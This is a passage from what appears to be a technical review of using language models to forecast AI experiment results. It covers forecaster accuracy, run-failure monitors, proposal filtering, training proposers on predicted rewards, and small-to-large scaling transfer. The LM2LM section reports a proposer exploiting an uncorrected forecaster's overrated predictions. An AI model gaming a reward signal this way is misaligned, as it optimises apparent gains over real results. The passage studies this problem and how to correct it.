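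A fresh test supports this. The 2-billion-parameter model scored 0.72 on 129 runs that new owners created after its training, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored 0.74. However, a standard statistical method that averages many decision trees scored 0.76 on the same runs using only numerical inputs. Loss curves have similar shapes across projects, so much of what the trained models learned may be those shapes rather than why a change works.

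Related runs also help when the model only sees them in its prompt. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of the three past runs with the most similar settings, excluding the question's own sweep. This cut the average error by 39% when the three were chosen from 1,726 runs, and by 10%, which could be chance, when they were chosen from only 17. A larger collection helps because it is more likely to contain something similar. Three randomly chosen runs cut the error by 3%. Choosing runs by keyword search cut it by 42% without the question's own sweep, and by 81% when the search could also choose from that sweep.

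*MLE-World* included a small test on three tasks left out of training, with 100 programs each. The trained model predicted the printed output correctly for 53.3% of the programs and DeepSeek for 42.1%, so the trained model's lead shrank from 37 points to 11. DeepSeek was slightly better at predicting the type of error, 63.7% to 60.3%. Most of the 300 programs failed, and new tasks reuse many familiar operations, such as loading images and adapting pretrained models. The result therefore mainly shows that knowledge of common programming failures carries over to new tasks, which is useful but only a small part of research judgment.

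Training on comparisons from leaderboards transferred fairly well to other AI papers but gave little or no advantage over GPT-5 on more distant subjects. The 8-billion-parameter model in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* was trained only on pairs about language processing. On 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, the version that had scored 77.1% scored 45.7%, GPT-5 scored 46.0%, and the best of the trained versions scored 49.1%. All three scores are below the 50% that a consistent guesser would get, although the test also included ideas with nearly equal results, which makes it harder. On Wen and colleagues' test pairs, which were built by a different method and cover several fields of AI, the best trained version reached 67.5%.

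*Language Models as AI Research World Models* provides the most direct test of forecasting in new environments. It uses five environments that all pretrain ordinary text-predicting models, with different designs and training recipes. The team took each in turn as the target, gave Claude Opus 5 a set of 244 records from the other four, and asked it to forecast the results of 71 interventions in the target. The prompt described the target's starting recipe but included no results from the target. The team also removed the 71 interventions and their near-duplicates from the records, so the model couldn't look up how the same change had worked elsewhere.

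| Target environment | No records | Records from the other four | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo3, 100 million parameters | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| OLMo3, 190 million parameters | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3, 153 million parameters | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Marin, 153 million parameters | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Nanochat, 149 million parameters | 0.57 | 0.71 | −0.17 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.36 |

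The correlation rose in every environment, but the rise was clearly larger than chance only in OLMo3-100M, Qwen3 and Nanochat. The average error in predicting the size of the gains fell by just 7%, so the records helped more with ranking the gains. A working laboratory would normally also have the results of the same intervention in other environments, so it might benefit more than this test suggests.

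Records from other environments had the opposite effect on the nearest-neighbour method, which did worse in all five environments than Claude Opus 5 did without any records. For example, one intervention used a variant of Muon, a fairly new optimiser, in Nanochat. The nearest-neighbour method compared the wording and code of this change with those of the 244 records and found similar changes in the other environments. Most of those had produced gains, so it predicted an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte, but the change made performance worse by 0.036 bits per byte.

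The nearest-neighbour method did not take into account that Nanochat's starting recipe already uses the Muon optimiser. A change that replaces an older optimiser in one environment may only disturb a well-chosen setting in another, even if its description is almost the same in both. Claude Opus 5, which could read the starting recipe but had no records, predicted a loss of 0.035. Its prediction was that close partly by luck, since repeated runs of Nanochat's starting system vary by about 0.006, but the nearest-neighbour method's error of 0.054 was about nine times that variation.

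The team picked this example to illustrate the problem, and a single case can't show how common it is. But the overall results on nanochat fit the explanation. The nearest-neighbour method ranked the nanochat interventions slightly worse than chance, while giving Claude Opus 5 the same records raised its correlation from 0.57 to 0.71. Claude Opus 5 had instructions to allow for differences between the recipes, and it seems to have followed them.

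The Muon case also suggests how to collect training records. Running the same intervention from several starting recipes would give the forecaster examples of both outcomes. This takes more runs per idea, but a laboratory that wants a forecaster for new environments probably needs these comparisons more than additional ideas.

### Where more records did not help

Zhao and colleagues' trained forecasters predicted the reward curves of RL runs poorly. The version of the 9-billion-parameter model that read only the curve and the settings scored −0.08 after training on 918 runs and −0.64 after training on 8,727. A score of −0.64 means that its typical error was 64% larger than the error from repeating the last value. Many of the extra runs were pretraining runs, whose losses fall smoothly, and the model may have learned to predict steady progress for noisy rewards too. Adding descriptions of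 the experiments made the decline smaller but did not prevent it. A later model, trained on a similar number of runs, scored 0.22 on the RL runs in a separate development set, so the problem may lie in the choice of runs or the training method. But a developer can't assume that more records of one kind of run will improve predictions of another.

Whether a run will fail is even harder to predict. Zhao and colleagues took 100 failed runs and 200 similar healthy ones, and asked forecasters which looked likely to fail. When the failure was only 2% of the planned run away, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 rated a failing run riskier than a healthy one 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When it was 10% away, the best figure was 67%.

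In a more realistic test, each monitor was allowed false alarms on one in five healthy runs. Excluding a monitor that had access to a quantity used to define many of the failures, the best one used decision trees on curve statistics and caught 41% of the failures. Language models given the full description and code caught 36%. If ten runs in a hundred were going to fail, the decision-tree monitor would stop about four of them, along with 18 of the 90 healthy runs, so most operators would do better not to use it.

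*MLE-World* has a similar weakness. It correctly predicted the printed output of 87% of programs that ran cleanly and 76% of those that crashed, but only 46% of those that ran out of time. Mistakes about timeouts waste the most computing time, because a program that crashes usually does so within seconds, while one that times out uses its whole allowance. The model identified every syntax error, since these are visible in the code, but to predict a timeout it has to estimate the running time from the size of the model being trained, the amount of data and the number of passes through it.

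More records would probably improve predictions of timeouts, because the program and the time limit contain most of the necessary information. They may not improve predictions of failing runs. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a curve of losses or rewards gives little warning of failure, and that a forecaster may need to see what researchers examine when a run looks wrong, such as the model's outputs or the gradients (the values used to adjust each parameter during training). If so, laboratories should store that information now, because they can't recover it from a loss curve later.

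### New scales

The five studies cover new interventions well but new environments only partly. None of them trained or prompted a forecaster with results from small runs and then tested it on much larger runs.

| Study | How the model gets experience | New interventions | New environments | Much larger scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Training | Yes, from later papers | Not tested separately | No |
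| *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* | Training | Yes | Yes, leaderboards in other fields | No |
| *MLE-World* | Training | Yes | Three tasks | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | Training and prompt | Yes, within known sweeps | Yes, new sweeps and some new sources | No |
| *Language Models as AI Research World Models* | Prompt | Yes, in five environments | Yes, in five pretraining environments | No |

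Several of these collections contain models of different sizes. Model size varies within and between sweeps in Zhao and colleagues' runs, but they divided the runs by sweep and by source, not by size. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* has 149 records from a 7-billion-parameter model, but it used them only for forecasts about that same model. Its test across environments used models of 100 to 190 million parameters, so the largest was less than twice the size of the smallest.

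The row for OLMo3-190M comes closest to testing whether records from a smaller model help predict results on a larger one, because its prompt included some records from the 100-million-parameter version of the same design. With the records, the correlation rose from 0.72 to 0.78 (95% interval for the change: −0.07 to +0.18), but the average error in the forecast gains grew by 8%. The records may have helped to rank the interventions, but they did not help to predict the size of the gains, even though the larger model was only about twice the size of the smaller one.

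## Does better prediction lead to better research choices?

A forecaster judges experiments that someone has already thought of, while a researcher also has to think of them. Even a perfect forecaster can only find the least bad item on a poor list. The bell-curve model from the earlier sections shows how the two skills combine. Suppose an agent's proposals have an average gain of *μ* with standard deviation *s*, and the forecaster's predictions have correlation *r* with the real gains. As before, *m* is the average value of the largest of *n* draws from a bell curve. The top-ranked proposal then has an expected gain of

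$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gain of the chosen proposal}] = \mu + r\,m\,s$$

A hypothetical agent's proposals lose two minutes on average, with a standard deviation of three minutes. If it writes ten proposals, *m* is 1.54. A forecaster whose predictions have a correlation of 0.7 with the actual results picks a proposal that saves 1.2 minutes on average, and a perfect forecaster picks one that saves 2.6. To save more than 2.6 minutes on average, the agent needs more proposals, better ones or more varied ones.

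There are two ways to use predictions. An agent can write many proposals and run only those with the highest predicted gain, which uses *r* but does not change *μ* or *s*. Or a developer can train the proposer (the model that writes the proposals) with predicted gain as its reward. This should raise *μ* but may shrink *s*.

### Learning from real results

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, the team ran every proposal instead of predicting its outcome, so the results show what a proposer can learn when each reward is a real measurement. The two tasks were training the 124-million-parameter model from earlier sections and training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems.

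The team first tried evolutionary search, which leaves the proposer's parameters unchanged. In the first round for the 124-million-parameter model, the proposer wrote 80 ideas and the system ran them all. In the next round, half the ideas were variants of those that had beaten the starting code, and the other half had to differ from all earlier ideas. The share of variants grew in later rounds. Within ten rounds, Claude Opus 4.5 cut the training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, still far behind the best human solution. On the mathematics task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% of the best student in a Stanford course that set the same problem. Only Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving in later rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 levelled off early.

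The team then used RL to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the proposer. In each round, they tested 128 ideas, using eight GPUs per idea. The reward was the reciprocal of the validation loss, or zero if the code failed. Over 68 rounds, the average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246, but the best reward in each round did not trend upward.

The rise in the average does not show that the working ideas got better. If every working idea had only matched the starting code, the increase in the share of working ideas from 63% to 80% would account for the whole rise. The average idea also still scored below the unchanged starting code, which has a loss of 3.255 and so scores 0.307.

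The proposer's ideas also became less varied. At the start, 51 of the 128 ideas were one of two simple changes, and by the end 119 were. One replaced the network's method of rescaling its internal values with an older one, and the other averaged the model's parameters over several points in training. The proposer's reasoning also became shorter, probably because ideas that followed long reasoning failed more often.

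The reward probably explains much of this. The best idea from the evolutionary search reached a loss of 3.141, which gives a reward of 0.318, only 3.6% more than the starting code. If the code for an idea that good failed more than about 3.5% of the time, its average reward would be lower than for making no change. A proposer trained on this reward therefore learns above all to avoid failure. In the invented example, suppose training raised the average saving per proposal from minus two minutes to zero but halved the spread. The best of ten proposals would then save 2.3 minutes, down from 2.6.

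The team tried showing the proposer its earlier ideas, rewarding longer reasoning and penalizing similar ideas. None clearly helped in the first rounds, and the team stopped the trials early. *REI* (2026), which trains a proposer to improve recommender systems, reports a similar collapse under standard RL. In that field, changing the loss formula improves the score quickly, while a richer model of users' interests may improve it only after several rounds of work, so RL favours changing the loss formula.

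### Filtering proposals

A filter speeds up search because the agent runs fewer bad proposals. Zheng and colleagues' agent, ForeAgent, achieved a sixfold speed-up. Foster and colleagues report a smaller speed-up on AIRS-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks. Their agents with a filter needed about 15 hours to match what the agent without one achieved in 24. Filtering raised the average score from 0.684 to 0.711, or to 0.729 when the filter could run small pilot experiments.

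*Language Models as AI Research World Models* measured regret directly, as the gap between the best of the three interventions the forecaster chose and the best of all sixteen. Across five pretraining environments, random choices had an average regret of 0.0111 bits per byte. Claude Opus 5's average regret was 0.0025 without any records and 0.0012 with records from other environments.

A better ranking doesn't guarantee a better choice, though. In the environment where the goal is to make a finished model run faster, Claude Opus 5 with records ranked the interventions much better overall than the nearest-neighbour method. But its choices fell 2.5 tokens per second short of the best option, compared with 1.6 for the nearest-neighbour method. This can happen because rank correlation counts mistakes anywhere in the list, while regret depends only on the top.

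The team also simulated longer searches in the 100-million-parameter environment. In each of eight rounds, sixteen new interventions arrived and the forecaster chose three of those still available. A forecaster that started with records from the same environment ended with a best gain 15.8% higher than one that started without records. With records from other environments, the best gain was 11.6% higher. All the forecasters received the same interventions, so the improvement came entirely from better choices.

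In *Verify Less, Evolve More*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model, which they call a critic, to predict whether a change to a machine learning program will improve the score, leave it the same or lower it. After training on about 26,500 examples, a 9-billion-parameter critic was right 60.7% of the time, compared with 46.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In each step of a search, Gemini proposed 16 changes, the critic judged each one 16 times, and the system ran only the change that the critic most often predicted would improve the score.

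With 30 real runs per task, the average final score was 38.8 without a filter, 39.9 with Gemini as its own filter and 41.5 with the critic. Much of the critic's advantage came from tasks on language models, where the score rose from 18.0 to 32.6. An untrained 9-billion-parameter model produced nearly the same gain when used as the filter, so the critic's training can't explain that gain. On the other tasks, the critic raised the score by 1.6 points over the unfiltered search. A larger critic was more accurate (63.3%), but its final score was no better (41.4).

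A critic's accuracy can be a poor guide to its value as a filter. Improvements become rare as a search goes on. If only five proposals in a hundred beat the current program, a critic that always predicts failure is right 95% of the time but can't help anyone choose between proposals. Bai and colleagues suspect that their critic drifted toward predicting failure when they continued to train it by RL during a search.

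### Predicted gains as rewards

Training the proposer takes many more evaluations than a search does. The RL experiment on the 124-million-parameter model needed about 8,700 runs, which was feasible because each took only 3.3 GPU-hours. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* calculates what RL would require for a 486-million-parameter model trained on 8 billion tokens, where each run takes about 45 GPU-hours. With 100 updates, 32 starting points per update and 8 proposals per starting point, RL would need 25,600 evaluations, which would take 1,152,000 GPU-hours and cost more than $16 million.

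A forecaster can supply the rewards much more cheaply, but the proposer then learns from the forecaster's mistakes. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, divide these mistakes into two parts. If *r* is the real score of a solution and *r̂* the predicted score, then

$$\hat{r} = r + b + \xi$$

Here *b* is the bias, the error that remains after averaging many predictions of the same solution, and *ξ* is the noise, which averages to zero. If the forecaster always overrates large models by ten points, longer training only makes the agent choose them more consistently. Noise raises the scores of different solutions in different rounds, so its effects mostly cancel out. Bias does harm only when it favours some solutions to a problem over others, because this kind of RL compares each solution with the average of its group.

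The team's bound on the remaining shortfall has one term for each effect. After *T* training steps of size *γ*, the gap between the best achievable average score and the agent's satisfies

$$\text{gap} \le C\,a^{T} + O(B^2) + O(\gamma V), \qquad 0 < a < 1$$

where *C* and *a* are constants, *B* is the largest bias and *V* is the variance of the updates, which grows with the prediction noise. More training shrinks the first term, and smaller steps shrink the third. The bias term contains neither *T* nor *γ*, so neither remedy reduces it.

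Yang and colleagues' method, World Model RL (WMRL), corrects the forecaster during training. It runs about 10% of the groups for real and uses the results to fit a curve that converts predicted scores into real ones. If solutions with a predicted score of 80 really score 50 on average, the curve replaces 80 with 50. WMRL refits the curve as new results arrive. It also weights the groups with real scores up to four times as heavily as the others, giving them more weight when predictions and results disagree. Under the team's assumptions, the bias term then shrinks towards zero as training goes on.

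The team tested the method on agents that write programs for Kaggle competitions. The forecaster was the same base model as the agent, without further training, so the agent couldn't gain knowledge from a stronger model. The table shows the average percentage of human competitors that the agents beat in 14 competitions that were not in the training set.

| Rewards used in training | 4B agent: score | 4B agent: GPU-hours | 9B agent: score | 9B agent: GPU-hours |
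|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.3 | – | 9.6 | – |
| Real scores only | 15.2 | 883 | 18.8 | 1,174 |
| Predicted scores only | 12.9 | 269 | 16.1 | 330 |
| WMRL | 16.4 | 286 | 21.6 | 349 |

Training on uncorrected predictions gave 71% of the improvement from real scores at both sizes, in less than a third of the computing time. Mixing in real scores without the two corrections gave 13.5 and 16.8, below training on real scores alone, so most of WMRL's gain over uncorrected predictions came from the corrections. The theory gives no reason to expect WMRL to beat real scores, and with 14 competitions its small lead may be luck, but matching real scores with this little computing time is still useful.

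The translation curve never decreases, so it can bring two predictions closer together but can't reverse their order. This is enough if the bias depends only on how good a solution is, as the team assumes in its proof. But if the forecaster ranks a harmful kind of change above a useful one, the curve can at best make their predictions equal.

### The LM2LM loop

LM2LM, the method in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, can reverse such a ranking, because it corrects the evidence behind the forecasts. The proposer is Qwen3.8-27B. The forecaster is GPT-6 Sol, which predicts gains from records in its prompt. Training has five steps:

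1. The team runs 100 proposals for real and gives the results to the forecaster as its first records.
2. The proposer receives a research environment and up to eight earlier results, and writes eight proposals.
3. The forecaster predicts each proposal's gain. The system divides the prediction by a typical gain for that environment and caps it, so that no single forecast dominates. Unusual kinds of change earn a small bonus, while repeated or unworkable proposals rank last.
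4. RL reinforces the proposals that score above their group's average.
5. At three points in training, the team runs 31 to 38 of the current proposer's highest-rated proposals for real and adds the results to the forecaster's records.

By the end of training, the forecaster had rated about 25,000 proposals, while the team had run only 200. Experiments, predictions and training together cost about $56,000.

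Each proposer wrote four proposals for each of 60 starting points in environments held out from training, and the team ran every proposal. The table covers ordinary text-predicting models and gives gains in thousandths of a bit per byte.

| Proposer | Average gain | Best of four | Proposals that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | −7.9 | 11.4 | 70.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B with 300 records in its prompt | 4.0 | 16.5 | 40.8% |
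| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 | 8.8 | 52.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol with 300 records in its prompt | 6.2 | 11.3 | 29.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B trained with LM2LM | 17.1 | 23.4 | 39.2% |

Training with GPT-6 Sol's forecasts thus led a 27-billion-parameter model to write better proposals, on average, than GPT-6 Sol writes itself. GPT-6 Sol is apparently better at identifying good proposals than at writing them. With records of the kind that improve forecasts, GPT-6 Sol wrote safer proposals, but their average gain did not rise, so better prediction does not by itself produce better proposals. Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B to imitate the 114 recorded proposals that had produced a gain lowered its average to −23.0.

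Unlike the RL experiment with real rewards, LM2LM raised the best results as well as the average. The gap between the average and the best of four still shrank, from 19.3 to 6.3. Some of this narrowing is good, because the trained proposer suggests fewer ideas that fail badly, but some may reflect a loss of variety.

The trained proposer's lead over GPT-6 Sol is also uneven. It had a higher average than GPT-6 Sol with records at only 51.7% of the starting points. Most of its advantage comes from the Qwen3 family of models, where it gained 67.6 and GPT-6 Sol with records gained 29.8. Without that family, its average gain is 4.4, compared with 3.1 for the best alternative. On the NanoChat family, GPT-6 Sol with records did better at all 17 starting points, although no proposer's gains there were much larger than the noise. The trained proposer's lead was more consistent on diffusion language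 models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. It did better than GPT-6 Sol with records at 72% of 18 starting points.

The team repeated the training without any Qwen3 environments or records to test whether the skill carries over to an unfamiliar family. The new proposer gained 53.7 on Qwen3, while GPT-6 Sol gained 20.2 without records and 21.6 with records from other families. The new proposer kept 78% of the improvement that training with Qwen3 had given. This is strong evidence that it learned more than a list of settings for each family. But the test used only two Qwen3 environments, and they share their training data and score with the OLMo-3 environments the proposer had trained on, so a family with different data might be harder.

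### What happens without correction

The study's most informative experiment is a control in which the forecaster kept its first 100 records throughout. The team extended training from 96 steps to 128 and regularly ran the current proposer's suggestions for held-out environments to measure how often the forecaster ranked two proposals correctly. This uncorrected forecaster ranked 72% of pairs correctly at step 16 but only 37% at step 128, so random rewards would have been better by then. The corrected forecaster still ranked 61% correctly at step 128.

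The forecaster had stayed the same, but the proposals were different. RL makes highly rated proposals more common, and a rating can be high because the proposal is good or because the forecaster overrates it. Once the proposer reliably includes the changes that the forecaster correctly rates highly, its proposals differ mainly in the changes that the forecaster misjudges, so further training favors the changes it overrates.

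For example, the forecaster misjudged a change to how much text the NanoChat model processes before each parameter update. The first 100 records contained no example of this change. The forecaster predicted a gain of 0.7 to 1.25 on the reward scale, but the real effect was a loss of about 1.46. The change appeared in about 30% of the NanoChat proposals at the start, and without correction that share rose to 79% by step 64. With correction, the team's first batch of real runs included seven proposals with this change, five of which made the model worse. The forecaster then predicted a loss of 1.66, and the share fell to 8%.

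Since the two proposers had diverged by then, the team also scored the corrected run's proposals with both the updated and the original records. At step 128, the forecaster ranked 61% of pairs correctly with the updated records and 44% with the original ones, so the fresh results improved its accuracy.

The choice of which proposals to run also matters. Checking the highest-rated ones led to an average gain of 17.1, while checking the same number at random led to 10.8. Starting with 200 records and never updating them gave 14.8, so updating on random checks was worse than not updating at all. One random check covered a change that worked in its own environment, and the forecaster began to recommend it widely. The change eventually made up 53% of the proposals for held-out OLMo-3 environments, where it did harm on average. Checking the top-rated proposals is less vulnerable to this, because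 a change that the forecaster overrates will be among them and soon be tested again.

When Bai and colleagues used their critic to train a proposer, they based the reward on the critic's majority judgment if at least 13 of its 16 judgments agreed, and ran the proposal otherwise. Only 36.3% of proposals needed a real run, so 10,000 real runs were enough for about 110 training steps instead of 40. The 9-billion-parameter proposer's final score was 25.2, compared with 19.6 when every reward came from a real run. *MLE-World* uses a similar rule to decide which programs its agent should run.

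Running experiments only when the critic is uncertain saves money but misses its confident mistakes. On Bai and colleagues' benchmark, this rule caught about 70% of the critic's errors. RL can exploit the other 30%, and training would not correct them because the critic's parameters stayed fixed. The team didn't report whether the critic's accuracy fell during training. In a smaller trial that used only the critic's verdicts, the proposer generally kept improving for up to 160 steps, but the team checked only two tasks. The critic had been trained on about 26,500 results, while the LM2LM forecaster began with 100, so broader training data may delay the problem. A cautious operator would run some of the top-rated proposals as well as the uncertain ones.

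None of these projects trained a model to forecast and then tested whether that same model wrote better proposals, a test that would be closer to what Greenblatt suggested. The projects that trained a proposer used a separate forecaster. LM2LM's tests also cover one proposal at a time rather than a whole research campaign, in which an experiment with a small expected gain can be worth running for the information it provides.

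The LM2LM control suggests that an operator who plans to run very many cheap experiments should not run them all in advance. Predictions can guide a proposer's training only while new tests of its current proposals keep correcting those predictions. LM2LM used half of its 200 runs for such tests. The operator also needs some randomly chosen runs to measure the forecaster's accuracy, because the forecaster is most likely to have overrated the proposals it rates highest.

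## When does a small experiment say anything about a large one?

Whether a change that improves small models also improves large ones doesn't depend on who predicts the result. The direct way to find out is to test the same change at more than one model size, as several teams have done for data mixtures, optimisers and whole model designs.

### Numbers, order and direction

A developer might use a small run to predict the large model's score, how several changes would rank, or only whether a change helps. Success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at the others. The table gives invented gains, in minutes saved, for three changes.

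| Model | Change A | Change B | Change C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | +5 | +3 | +1 |
| Large, if order and direction both hold | +2 | +1.2 | +0.4 |
| Large, if only the order holds | +1 | −1 | −3 |
| Large, if only the direction holds | +1 | +2 | +4 |

When only the order of the effects holds, the rank correlation between small and large experiments is still 1, but a developer who adopted all three changes would slow training down. The order is enough to pick the best of several changes. Adopting every change that helps also requires knowing the direction of each effect, and deciding whether a large run is worth its price requires knowing the effect's size.

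*Predictable Scaling* (2026) notes that a predictor can rank changes correctly but get the sizes of the gaps between them wrong. It calculates rank correlation only over changes whose measured effect exceeds the noise, because the order of the rest is arbitrary. The same precaution applies when comparing small experiments with large ones, because two changes with nearly equal gains will often swap places in a larger experiment by chance.

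### Fitting a curve

The usual way to extrapolate a score is to fit a scaling law, a formula that relates the loss *L* to the computing *C* used in training:

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

*E* is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model gets because text is partly unpredictable. The rest is excess loss, which shrinks by the same factor each time compute grows tenfold. The numbers below roughly follow a curve that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) fitted to small Transformers, the standard design for language models, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

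Suppose runs of 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations end with losses of 4.70 and 3.73, and *E* is 1.9. Subtracting *E* leaves excess losses of 2.80 and 1.83, so a hundredfold increase in computing divides the excess by 1.53, which makes *α* about 0.092. Reaching 10²² operations takes two more hundredfold increases, so the excess there should be 1.83 / 1.53², or 0.78, and the predicted loss is 2.68.

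Seed noise with a standard deviation of 0.004 in each run would shift this prediction by only about 0.006. The choice of *E* matters much more. Published estimates for similar text range from about 1.7 to 2.0, which give predictions of 2.63 and 2.71. A third run at 10¹⁷ would hardly help to choose between these values, because they imply losses of 4.168 and 4.161 at that size, which differ by less than two standard deviations of the noise.

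An uncertainty of 0.08 is larger than the gain from most interventions. But two recipes that train on the same data share the same *E*, so most of the error cancels in a comparison, and extrapolating the gap between them is much more reliable than extrapolating either loss. If another recipe's loss is 0.02 lower in both small runs, its predicted lead at 10²² is 0.015 when *E* is 1.7 and 0.014 when *E* is 2.0.

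*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that scaling laws extend down to very small models, but only if every run in the fit is fully tuned. A badly tuned run lies above the curve and distorts the fit. The study recommends careful use of small experiments for questions about model design, but describes them as less promising for questions about training data.

### When two curves cross

Extrapolating the gap in loss between two training recipes requires runs at more than one size, because the gap can change sign. In an invented example, recipe A has an excess loss of 2.00*x*^(−0.08) and recipe B has 2.10*x*^(−0.09), where *x* is compute as a multiple of the smallest run's. A has the lower excess loss in the smallest run, but B has the lower excess loss once *x* exceeds about 130.

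| Computing (*x*) | Excess loss, A | Excess loss, B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | 2.100 | −0.10 |
| 10 | 1.664 | 1.707 | −0.04 |
| 100 | 1.384 | 1.387 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.151 | 1.128 | +0.02 |
| 10,000 | 0.957 | 0.917 | +0.04 |

The curves cross where *x*^0.01 equals 2.10 / 2.00, at about 131 times the size of the smallest run. At the smallest size, A leads by 25 times the seed noise, so repeating that run would only make the wrong choice look more certain. In one pair of runs at ten times the size, A's lead falls by more than half, a sign that B may overtake it at larger sizes.

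The warning is imprecise, though. With seed noise of 0.004, the runs at 1 and 10 give a 95% interval for the crossing of about 40 to 1,200. Running the larger pair at 100 instead narrows the interval to between 60 and 370, even though the gap at 100 is too small to measure. Spacing the sizes widely helps more than measuring the gap precisely at any one size.

Real curves can cross over a much smaller range. A developer who is short of text can train a model on the same text several times, and *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) measured how many repetitions work best. On text derived from Wikipedia, a model with 35 million parameters had a lower loss with 36 repetitions than with 24. At 80 million parameters, 24 repetitions gave a loss 0.139 lower than 36 did. According to the study, a more precise curve for the smaller model would not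 have revealed the change.

A plausible cause of this reversal is that larger models memorise repeated text more easily. A forecaster given this fact could have predicted that the best number of repetitions would fall as models grow, even if not the model size at which the reversal would happen.

### Where small runs have been a good guide

Data mixtures provide some of the best evidence that a ranking can hold across a large change in model size. Developers train language models on text from many sources and must choose the proportions. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, studied this choice while developing Olmo 3, an open family of language models. They divided a web collection into 24 topics. For each mixture, they trained a model with a billion parameters and a proxy, a smaller model that stands in for it. They scored each model by the average number of bits per byte it needed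 to encode the correct answers to 52 tasks.

Proxies with 15 million or more parameters ranked the mixtures much as the large models did, with a rank correlation of about 0.89. For proxies with 1 million parameters, the correlation was only 0.73. By the bell-curve formula from earlier sections, choosing the mixture the proxy ranked highest would capture about 90% of the best available gain with the larger proxies and 75% with the smaller ones. An earlier method called for 1-million-parameter proxies, but the team read its code and found that the models had closer to 15 million parameters.

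Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so a 30-million-parameter proxy trained on 3 billion tokens uses about 1/1,100 as much compute as a billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion. The team recommends at least 75 proxy runs for 24 topics, and 75 runs use about 7% of the compute of one large run.

The proxies were less reliable for finding the exact optimum. Chen, Murray and colleagues fitted a formula to the proxies' results and solved for the mixture with the best predicted score, but that mixture was not the best at a billion parameters. Moving it closer to the natural proportions of the data improved the real score, even though the formula predicted a worse one. An agent that optimises hard against small experiments will exploit their quirks, much as a proposer exploits a forecaster's mistakes.

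Another test of transfer comes from autoresearch, a system by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. In autoresearch, an AI agent edits training code, runs a short experiment, keeps the change if the loss improves, and repeats. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. It worked on a 12-layer model in nanochat, Karpathy's small training program, where a model that size trains in about five minutes.

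nanochat's *Leaderboard*, which contains Karpathy's own notes, records what happened when the changes went into a 24-layer model. The measure is the time that eight GPUs need to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on a set of 22 tests. The time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or by 11%. Luck is an unlikely explanation. Seven identical runs before the changes scored between 0.251 and 0.268, where matching GPT-2 takes 0.2565. Five runs with the changes averaged 0.269, above the best of the seven, on about 8% less training data. In a comment on Hacker News, Karpathy wrote that a second round cut the time to 1.65 hours and included new pieces of architecture as well as new settings.

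This is good evidence that the 20 changes help as a bundle, but a few of them might be useless or harmful at 24 layers. Karpathy also did not report trying the rejected changes on the larger model, so the result doesn't show how often five-minute runs lead to rejecting changes that would have worked there. The larger run takes only about twenty times as long as the small one, while frontier runs are many thousands of times larger.

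One setting in the same notes did not transfer. Karpathy had tuned the batch size, the amount of text processed before each parameter update, to half a million tokens on the 12-layer model, but a 26-layer model did better with a million. He then replaced the fixed number with a formula that calculates batch size from the number of layers. Developers can use such a formula for model sizes nobody has tuned, as long as the trend continues.

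### How training settings scramble the order

The billion-parameter models in *Olmix* all used the same training settings, whereas a developer preparing an expensive run would tune the settings to suit the chosen data. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether developers can still use small runs to choose the right data when each large model gets its own tuning. It compared 23 data recipes, which differed in sources, filtering and removal of duplicates, using more than 20,000 training runs.

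With standard learning rates, three kinds of proxy with 70 to 125 million parameters ranked the recipes only roughly as the tuned large models did, with rank correlations below 0.75. When the team lowered the proxies' learning rate below 0.0001, all three correlations rose above 0.92. The lower rate also led to better choices of recipe. With the standard rates, a developer who took forward only the proxies' few top-ranked recipes could end up with a validation loss more than 0.25 higher than the best recipe's.

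The team explains the effect with a single training step. If the learning rate is *η*, the step changes the validation loss by approximately

$$\Delta \ell \approx -\eta\, g + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^2 h$$

Here *g* measures how much a step that helps on the training data also helps on the validation data, and *h* measures how sharply the loss curves upwards along the step. Suppose one data set has *g* = 2 and *h* = 4, and another has *g* = 1.5 and *h* = 1. At a learning rate of 0.1, the first lowers the loss by 0.18 and the second by 0.145. At 0.5, the first lowers it by 0.5 and the second by 0.625, so the order reverses. At a very small learning rate, the comparison depends almost entirely on *g*, which reflects how closely the data resemble the validation text.

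A proxy trained this way is a poor language model, and its score doesn't predict the large model's score. Wang and colleagues gave up predicting the score in order to preserve the ranking. Their proof covers only a simplified type of network, and their experiments cover only models of up to a billion parameters, trained on each text once. Still, a small experiment evidently doesn't have to replicate the large one closely, and sometimes it works better when it doesn't.

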